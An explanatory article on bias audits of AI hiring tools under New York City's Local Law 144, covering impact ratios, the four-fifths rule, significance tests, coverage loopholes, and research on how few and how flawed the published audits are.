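# Bias audits as a regulatory tool for AI systems: enforcement, resources and disputes over what counts as unfair

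## What a bias audit measures and why laws began to require one

A bias audit tests, usually with statistics, whether an automated system treats groups of people differently. The groups are those protected by discrimination law, most often defined by race and sex. The system typically sorts people, for example by ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. An auditor splits the system's outputs for a large number of people by group and compares the results. Most of the law on bias audits concerns hiring, where more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes the city's law in *Working it out* as the first to mandate bias audits of algorithms.

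The institute calls a bias audit "targeted, non-comprehensive". An auditor can finish one without learning whether the people a tool recommends do the job well, or whether the tool works at all.

### Kinds of audit and auditor

An impact assessment describes a system's purpose, its risks and the safeguards around it, and is written by an organisation. It may contain no statistics on bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) separates risk assessments, done before a system goes into use, from evaluations of its effects afterwards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) draws the line by result and requires an external audit to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. New York's audits are a borderline case by that standard because the city sets no ratio that a tool must reach.

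A security audit, unlike a bias audit, looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use to steal data or take over the system. Software with none of these weaknesses may still recommend people from one group half as often as people from another.

Researchers and journalists also test systems from outside, often without the owner's cooperation. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers made-up applications that differ in some detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race, and count the replies. One such study sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the method cannot show how an employer reached its decisions or what part an algorithm played in them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) credits academics, journalists and non-profit groups with exposing weaknesses in AI systems, but notes that their work does not conventionally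 count as auditing.

Writers usually classify audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, the company tests its own product. In a second-party audit, it hires an outside firm. Definitions of "third-party" differ. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations that have no contract with the developer, while *Outsider Oversight* uses it for ostensibly independent bodies engaged specifically to do the audit. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, but that was a second-party audit under the stricter definition.

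The label matters because statutes tend to use the word "independent" without further detail. New York requires an independent auditor, but the Ada Lovelace Institute classes the auditors who do this work as second-party. Regulators can also inspect systems themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes this as checking whether a system complies with the rules and norms of the place where it operates, which is a broader question than bias. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, so the term in a law could refer to a self-assessment or a rigorous outside review with access to the data.

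### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out a protected group at an excessive rate, whatever the employer intended. *Understanding Adverse Impact* (2022), from the Washington State Department of Enterprise Services, gives written tests and interviews as examples. Bias audits mainly concern disparate impact, because they compare outcomes, which reveal little about intent.

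A gap is also only the first step in a disparate-impact case, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. The claimant starts with statistical evidence that a practice has harmed a protected group. The employer may then justify the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. For example, a warehouse might use a lifting test that far fewer women than men pass. If the job consists of lifting boxes as heavy as those in the test, the employer has a defence. The claimant can still counter it by identifying another test that would serve the employer as well and exclude fewer women.

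Even the opening statistics can be disputed. Watkins and colleagues give the example of hiring firefighters for Brooklyn. A court could compare the share of women among them with the share in Brooklyn, where the firefighters serve, or in the whole city, from which the applicants come. Some claimants have lost because they chose too broad a population. Two reliable statistical tests, the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, can also occasionally give conflicting results for the same figures.

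A bias audit provides evidence only for that opening stage. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, treats the main test of any screening device as whether it measures what the job requires. Selection figures don't show this, so a tool that measures a skill the job needs may be lawful despite a large gap between groups, and a tool that measures nothing relevant may be unlawful even if the gap is modest.

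The employer's burden of proof at the job-related stage is now in dispute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, reasoning that they pressed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. That is a lighter burden than the existing guidelines impose, which is to show that the practice is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". A claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and must identify an equally effective alternative that would narrow it.

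The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green noted in *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and it leaves private suits and state-law claims standing, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the Justice Department and the EEOC had already dropped disparate-impact theory from their own civil rights work after a 2025 executive order. The new opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). With less federal pressure, whether employers test depends more on private lawsuits and on state and city requirements.

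### Selection rates, impact ratios and sample size

Most hiring audits use arithmetic from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool selects or recommends. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

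Under the four-fifths rule, set out in the section of the guidelines codified as the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If 39 of them had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

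One applicant should not matter that much, and the guidelines contain exceptions. A gap smaller than one-fifth can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Watkins and colleagues report that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

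The ratio also depends on what the auditor chooses to count. Suppose 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is a comfortable 0.92, yet the tool rejects women five times as often as men. Watkins and colleagues point out that a ratio of rejection rates will not usually match a ratio of selection rates. Selection is also only one of the things an auditor can compare. A system can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another, as the argument over the COMPAS criminal risk score showed.

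Small samples need a significance test because chance alone can produce an alarming ratio. If ten men and ten women apply and five men and three women advance, the women's ratio is 0.6, but a single extra woman would have lifted it to 0.8. The usual check is the two-sample z-test. The auditor takes the difference between the two selection rates and divides it by the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if the tool really selected from both groups at the same rate. In the form that Bommasani and colleagues use, with the group that has the higher rate placed first so that the result is positive:

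$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{s_1 n_1 + s_2 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A value of 1.96 or more counts as significant because chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. Bommasani and colleagues find adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also significant. The table applies their standard to invented figures.

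| Applicants in each group | Men advancing | Women advancing | Women's impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.91 | No: the gap could easily be chance |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.42 | No, on either condition |
| 1,000 | 500 | 390 | 0.78 | 4.95 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 0.96 | 2.83 | No: significant, but small |

The top row has only ten applicants in each group, too few to show whether the tool has an adverse impact, so an auditor's finding of "no adverse impact" would mean very little. When samples are this small, the guidelines let agencies consider results over a longer period or results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Using this extra data increases statistical power but may obscure what happened at one employer.

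Under the guidelines, federal agencies first examine the whole selection process for a job, and they usually don't look at its separate parts if the process shows no adverse impact overall. A modern bias audit tests only one part, the software, which may be fair even if the whole process is unfair, or the reverse. Gerchick and colleagues note that hiring often involves several connected tools along with human decision-makers, so an audit of one tool in isolation is incomplete.

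The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. A proposal to do so has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not change state or city rules that use the same ratio.

### The case for requiring audits

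The 1978 guidelines already called on employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affected each group and to have them ready for inspection, but those records normally stayed in the employer's files. Rejected applicants saw only their own results, so they usually lacked the statistics on hundreds or thousands of people that a disparate-impact claim has to begin with. Supporters of mandatory audits wanted employers to publish selection rates by group so that applicants, journalists and lawyers could see which tools deserved a closer look.

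They also expected audits to deter the use of biased tools. An employer that knows it will have to post a poor ratio on its website has a reason to test the tool early, and to fix or drop it before publishing the result. Vendors should face the same pressure. Bommasani and colleagues cite figures showing that, as of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. An improvement by such a vendor would reach many employers that could not easily have made it alone.

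Some early expectations went well beyond this. Gerchick and colleagues collected news reports from the summer of 2023 stating that New York's law made companies prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias, which no test of selection rates could do. The more modest hopes are reasonable, but whether they are met depends on the design of the law.

A law requiring bias audits has to cover software that influences decisions as well as software that makes them alone. Otherwise, it would miss a tool whose scores a recruiter follows nine times in ten. Where employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, a situation researchers call "null compliance".

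To do the test, auditors need the tool's real outputs, the race and sex of the people it scored, and an agreed method. The Ada Lovelace Institute has pointed to a lack of standardised tests for bias in different settings, which leaves much to the auditor's judgment. A client who pays the auditor may hope to influence that judgment. Gerchick and colleagues list the resulting worries: "audit washing", in which a weak audit gives a company credibility it hasn't earned, and "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that gives the most flattering figures. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* collects possible safeguards, including a ban on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor.

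Finally, someone with legal authority has to be able to check the result. An agency needs to obtain the counts behind a published ratio and repeat the calculation. If it only confirms that a web page exists, it cannot tell a careful audit from a worthless one. It also needs a way to act when the data is missing. Under the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies could infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required data if a group was underrepresented in its workforce compared with the relevant labour market.

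## New York City's Local Law 144: what the audit must contain

Local Law 144 began as a bill to regulate companies that sell hiring software. Brooklyn councilwoman Laurie Cumbo sponsored it, and it reached the City Council on February 27, 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020). The bill would have required vendors to provide a bias audit before selling a tool and to offer further audits afterwards, as Maurer (2020) explained in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*.

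Civil rights groups wanted regulation but objected to the bill's text. The New York Civil Liberties Union opposed it because it would "give cover to vendors" of discriminatory systems (NYCLU 2020). A group of civil rights and labour organisations asked the Council to make employers and vendors measure disparate impacts, remedy them and consider less discriminatory alternatives (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *Int. 1894-2020*, 2020). The Council required disparate impacts to be measured but did not require anyone to remedy them.

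The final text also moved the duty from vendors to employers. On November 10, 2021, the day of the vote, the New York City Council (2021) still described the bill as a ban on selling unaudited tools, but the text that passed regulates their use. The mayor returned the bill unsigned in December, and it became law. An employer is responsible for a missing audit even though it may not have the vendor's code or data from the vendor's other customers.

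The law took effect on January 1, 2023, before the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible for it, had finished writing the rules. The department published drafts in September and December 2022. It postponed enforcement to April 15, 2023 because of the volume of comments, as Epstein Becker Green reported. The second draft drew another 175 pages of comments, according to the audit firm DCI Consulting on JD Supra. The department issued its final rules in April and began enforcement on July 5, 2023.

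### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). A tool is an AEDT if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

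Under the rules, a tool meets the "substantially" part of the definition only if the employer uses it in one of three ways. The examples come from slides for the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

- The employer relies solely on the output. For example, résumé software alone decides who gets an interview.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion. For example, recruiters score applicants too, but the software's score counts for more.
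- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. For example, recruiters pick ten people to interview, and the software then removes those who aren't a "good fit".

The rules exclude most software that substantially assists a recruiter, in the ordinary sense of those words, without being the most important factor in the decision. The September draft had also covered tools that "modify" a human conclusion, but the department deleted that word in December, saying it wanted a more focused definition. According to the National Law Review, the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision or the most significant one.

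One late change, however, extended the rules to simpler statistical software. The drafts had covered only models that developers refined through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, which are ways of checking a model on examples it has not learned from. The final rules dropped that condition.

An employer can still avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives each hiring criterion. Suppose a software score counts for 40% of the decision, experience for 30% and a recruiter's rating for 30%. The law applies because the software score has the most weight. If each criterion counts for a third, the law does not cover the same software, because no criterion outweighs the others.

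A tool can also dominate a decision when it officially has the same weight as recruiters' ratings. If recruiters rate almost everyone 7 or 8 out of 10 while the software's scores range from 1 to 10, the software's scores will largely determine the ranking. The rules give no method for measuring this influence. Employers decide for themselves whether it is large enough for the law to apply, and they don't have to file their reasons with the city. When an employer posts no audit, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it broke the law or decided the law didn't apply, a problem known as null compliance. The department advises employers to record which tools they use and how, but only as a "compliance tip".

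Other uses fall outside the law, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Software that searches a résumé bank and invites people to apply needs no audit because those people are not yet candidates for a specific job. An employer could therefore use an unaudited tool to decide who hears about a vacancy. The law also applies only to jobs with a link to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

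The statutory definition is still in use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, adopts it unchanged.

### What employers must do

An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped make or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having one.

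Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary must state when the audit took place and where the data came from. For each group, it must give the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio. It must also give the number of people assessed whose race or sex was unknown. The department added the applicant numbers only in the final rules. Without them, readers could not have known how many people each ratio was based on. The employer must leave the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

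Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use an automated employment decision tool and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, objected in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page that the wait would prolong staff shortages. The department's answer largely removes the delay, because an employer can post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, start using the tool for any job, regardless of when it advertised the job. However, a candidate who applies through another site may never see the notice.

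The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation under other laws. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) calls this a right to "opt out". But under the rules, employers do not have to provide an alternative process, so candidates may have only a right to ask for one. Employers must also disclose the type and source of the data the tool uses and their policy on keeping it.

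The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and any others on the same day, and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so thirty days of use could cost an employer as much as $44,000. Failing to give a required notice is also a separate violation. However, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

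The law sets no pass mark and requires no action when an audit finds a disparity. One of the city's examples has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published this figure would have met its audit duty and could keep using the tool.

An employer that complies with Local Law 144 might still be breaking discrimination law. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and New York State has amended its Human Rights Law to cover disparate impact, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A published impact ratio could therefore help a claimant even though it carries no penalty under Local Law 144.

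### Selection rates and the choice of groups

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios as under the 1978 federal guidelines. The auditor compares the sexes, then racial and ethnic groups, and then combinations of sex and race, which the rules call intersectional categories. If the tool sorts people into classes, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each class.

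The rules illustrate this with a résumé screener and 2,571 applicants whose race and sex were known. The calculations exclude another 250 people the tool assessed, whose race or sex was unknown. The impact ratio is 0.979 for women and 0.84 for Black applicants. In the intersectional table, the ratio for Black men is 0.806, and the ratio for Native American women, 0.789, is the only one below four-fifths.

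But only 17 Native American women applied, and the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rules also allow the auditor to exclude this group because it makes up less than 2% of the data, which would leave every ratio in the summary above 0.8. The auditor would have to justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

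A minimum number of applicants would have been a better test than a percentage for deciding whether a group is too small. In the city's other example, which has 168 applicants, the auditor has to calculate a ratio for four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4% of the sample. DCI Consulting warned readers to treat such figures with caution. In a sample of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, even though it is large enough for a reliable result.

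The required audit covers only the groups that employers already use when they report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC, which leaves out age and disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50, or every applicant with a speech impairment, could have an impact ratio of 1 in every required table. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), 20 organisations had urged the Council to protect disabled people, whose employment rate they put at about 34%, compared with 79% for people without disabilities. The rules set only a minimum, so an auditor may test for other traits, but the law does not require employers to ask for this.

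### Scoring rates and the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to set the cutoff. These tools produce no selections to count, so the department had to find a substitute measure.

The first draft of the law's rules required auditors to divide each group's average score by the highest group average. This ratio depends on the scoring scale. If two groups average 60 and 45 points, the lower group's ratio is 0.75. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio rises to 0.91, although every applicant keeps the same rank. *Local Law 144* (2023), a technical paper named after the law, found that the ratio of averages consistently under-detects bias.

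The final rules use the scoring rate instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates each group's scoring rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. Adding points to every score no longer changes the result, and a few extreme scores have little effect. The paper describes this as an improvement but still unreliable. The method amounts to assuming that half of all applicants succeed.

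Few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose groups A and B have 500 applicants each, and 260 people from A and 240 from B score above the median. The employer interviews the 100 people with the highest scores, 70 from A and 30 from B. The table also gives the z statistic, which counts as significant at 1.96 or more.

| What the auditor counts | Group A | Group B | B's impact ratio | z |
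|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above the median | 260 of 500 (52%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Places in the top 100 | 70 of 500 (14%) | 30 of 500 (6%) | 0.43 | 4.22 |

Applicants from B are less than half as likely to get an interview, and chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. But the required figure, 0.92, would not raise concern on its own. The rules for scoring tools require the auditor to publish only the first row, though the auditor could publish the second as well.

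The audit firm Holistic AI warned the department in January 2023 that the measure could be misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks. In a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, half of group A scores about 90 and the other half about 10. Everyone in group B scores close to 50, half of them just above the median and half just below. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews the top quarter of candidates, all of them will be from group A.

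### Historical, test and pooled data

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use on candidates or on employees seeking promotion. Employers may limit the data to one region or period, though the department tells them to explain why. They may not guess an applicant's race or sex from a name or use software to infer it. This rule avoids one source of error, but employers that never asked for the information have no usable data of their own.

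An employer may rely on test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The phrase is confusing because statistical significance describes a difference between groups, not an audit. The department has set no threshold for how much data is enough and leaves that decision to the auditor. It has also set no standards for test data, which the rules define only as data that is not historical. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained or generated it. An employer with three years of sufficient records cannot use test data.

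Auditors may also pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, and the employers in the pool need not have been hiring for similar jobs.

A pooled figure can hide one employer's results. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women at one company, for an impact ratio of 0.60. The company adds its records to a pool in which the tool selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women. The combined ratio is 0.95, and the company may publish that figure.

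## What employers published under the New York law

New York City keeps no public register of the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires, so researchers have to search employers' websites one by one. Several people have tried this since enforcement began in July 2023 and found few audits.

### The first audits

In *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 article for the Cybersecurity Law Report, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies. The search covered the city's 20 largest employers, as well as companies that auditors listed as clients. Lawyers and auditors also supplied tips.

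| Employer | Applications assessed | Lowest published impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| NBC Universal | 4.1 million, pooled from several employers | 0.82 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| The Hartford | 140 for one job and 136 for another | 0.33 |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 |

Every ratio from the three large samples is above 0.8. The Hartford's lowest ratio came from a group of fewer than ten applicants, and according to its audit, such figures "may be volatile or meaningless". Groups of at least 15 applicants also had ratios of 0.65, 0.77 and 0.79, but those samples are small too. Frito-Lay left out the applicant numbers that the city's final rules require.

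That autumn, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger search, reported in *Null Compliance*. They trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending no more than 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked everything the students had found.

| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
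|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and the notice that tells candidates about the tool. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample overrepresents professional jobs. The team also drew its sample from a list that included employers whose audits it had found in a pilot search, which probably raised the share with an audit.

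Employers put the audits in page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages when looking for an audit. When they thought they might have found one, they were right only 31% of the time, because large companies also post privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that laws meant to inform people can leave them with a lot of work.

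### Why a missing audit proves little

The 5% figure is the share of all 391 employers that published audits. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of those employers the law covers. If it covered only 20 of them, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If it covered 200, they would mean 9%.

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this gap in public knowledge. An employer with no visible audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have completed an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere hard to find.

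The researchers asked employers to correct any mistakes, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the researchers had missed. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another company posted an audit on its website with a long disclaimer stating that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool.

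Lawyers and auditors gave Fleischer-Black similar explanations. Paul White, an auditor, said several clients put their audits aside after the final rules narrowed the definition of a covered tool, because they believed their recruiters had enough influence over decisions to put their tools outside it. Some companies considered excluding New York jobs from automated screening. Others may have thought the duty to publish only required them to inform candidates.

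The city's enforcement agency also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a State Comptroller's report summarised by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local news blog.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while a missing audit can lead only to a city fine. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. A company's lawyers might advise it to risk the fine.

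The published results fit this explanation. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct audit reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

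This evidence is indirect. The employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the tool, and the auditors gave impressions rather than figures. But the evidence is strong enough to rule out using the published ratios to estimate how fair hiring software in New York is overall.

### A collection of 116 audits

By September 2024, a public tracker of audits listed 25 companies, two of which had since removed their reports, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom had set up that tracker, assembled the fullest collection. They spent hundreds of hours searching, starting when the law took effect, and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool, one type of job and one year.

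The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. An industry survey they cite found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the comparison does not prove that hundreds of companies are breaking it. The researchers also expect they missed some audits.

Some employers and auditors erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address. Researchers left out another report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, although the law requires an audit every year. The other employers may have stopped using their tools, hidden the new audit or never commissioned one.

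About 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one places it in the 53%. The nine low ratios in the earlier study could have come from as many as nine of its 13 reports.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. These comparisons involve more and smaller groups, and an audit that compares a dozen small groups will often produce a low ratio by chance. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for a group of White applicants. In the remaining 59%, the groups with the highest and lowest rates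 varied.

### Errors, random numbers and repeated results

The city's definition compares each group's rate with the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Most of these were DCI Consulting's audits of HireVue tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer or Burlington, which combined the data in a way that did not always use the highest rate as the comparison. Another auditor apparently chose the highest rate only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

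The choice of comparison group can change whether a tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a large group and 45% of a third group. The third group's ratio is 0.75 (0.45/0.60) if the auditor compares it with the small group, but 0.90 (0.45/0.50) if the auditor compares it with the large group, which also gives the small group a ratio of 1.20. Comparing with the large group may make more statistical sense, but a reader who sees only the 0.90 would not know that the official formula gives 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold.

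In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. Without this date, a reader can't check whether the employer had the tool audited before using it. The job was missing from 62% of the audits, though the law does not explicitly require it, and the auditor's name was missing from 3.4%. In a few tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections printed beside it.

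Even a correct ratio can mislead a reader who doesn't know what the tool selects people for. HackerRank's plagiarism detector flags candidates for possible cheating, so being "selected" is bad for them, and the group with the lowest selection rate fares best. The researchers left this tool out of their analysis of ratios.

Three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had no apparent connection with the tool. In one audit, published by Landed and Conductor AI in 2024, the applicants' scores came from `random.uniform`, a command in the Python programming language that picks a number at random from a given range. The applicant's race or sex does not affect the number, so all groups will have similar scoring rates if the sample is large enough,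 even if the real tool rejects every Black applicant.

Test data can be more useful if it makes the tool do its usual work. The software company FairNow creates synthetic résumés for this purpose, according to the OECD's *FairNow*. An auditor can run such résumés through a tool and record its scores. The scores show how the tool behaves, although they depend on how closely the résumés resemble those of real applicants.

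Readers often cannot tell whose applicants the historical data describes. Gerchick and colleagues found "silent duplicates", which are audits posted by different employers with the same numbers of applicants and the same ratios. All of them were in reports by DCI Consulting, and all but one described HireVue tools. For example, the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results.

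The repeats may be legal, since the rules let employers pool their data. But a reader who found the same ratio on four companies' websites might count it as four pieces of evidence when it is only one. The duplicates also make percentages like the 53% and 54% less informative, because several of the 116 audits may rest on the same applicants.

### How much missing data could change the results

Many applicants decline to give their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for more than half.

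An auditor can calculate how much the missing information might matter. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and that *x* other applicants gave no information. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all *x* applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them all. The number selected stays at *s*, but the group grows to *n* + *x*. The rate is highest if all *x* belong to the group and the tool selected them all. This gives the limits that Gerchick and colleagues used:

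$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\leq\; \text{true selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both limits by the top group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, a tool might select 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, while 40 other applicants do not state their group. If the top group's selection rate is 0.55, the published impact ratio is 0.50/0.55, or 0.91. But if all 40 belong to the group, its true selection rate could be as low as 50/140, or 0.36, if none of them were selected, and as high as 90/140, or 0.64, if all of them were. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.17. At the upper end, the group would have the highest selection rate and become the standard of comparison, and the former top group's ratio would be 0.86.

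The range narrows if the auditor knows more about the 40 applicants. The table keeps the top group's rate at 0.55 throughout.

| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 40 applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| The tool selected 20 of them | 0.76 | 1.06 |
| Ten belong to the group, but their results are unknown | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The last row applies if the group makes up a quarter of the known applicants and the auditor assumes the same share among the unknown ones.

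Gerchick and colleagues applied both assumptions about group membership to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. When they allowed all of these applicants to belong to the group they were examining, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

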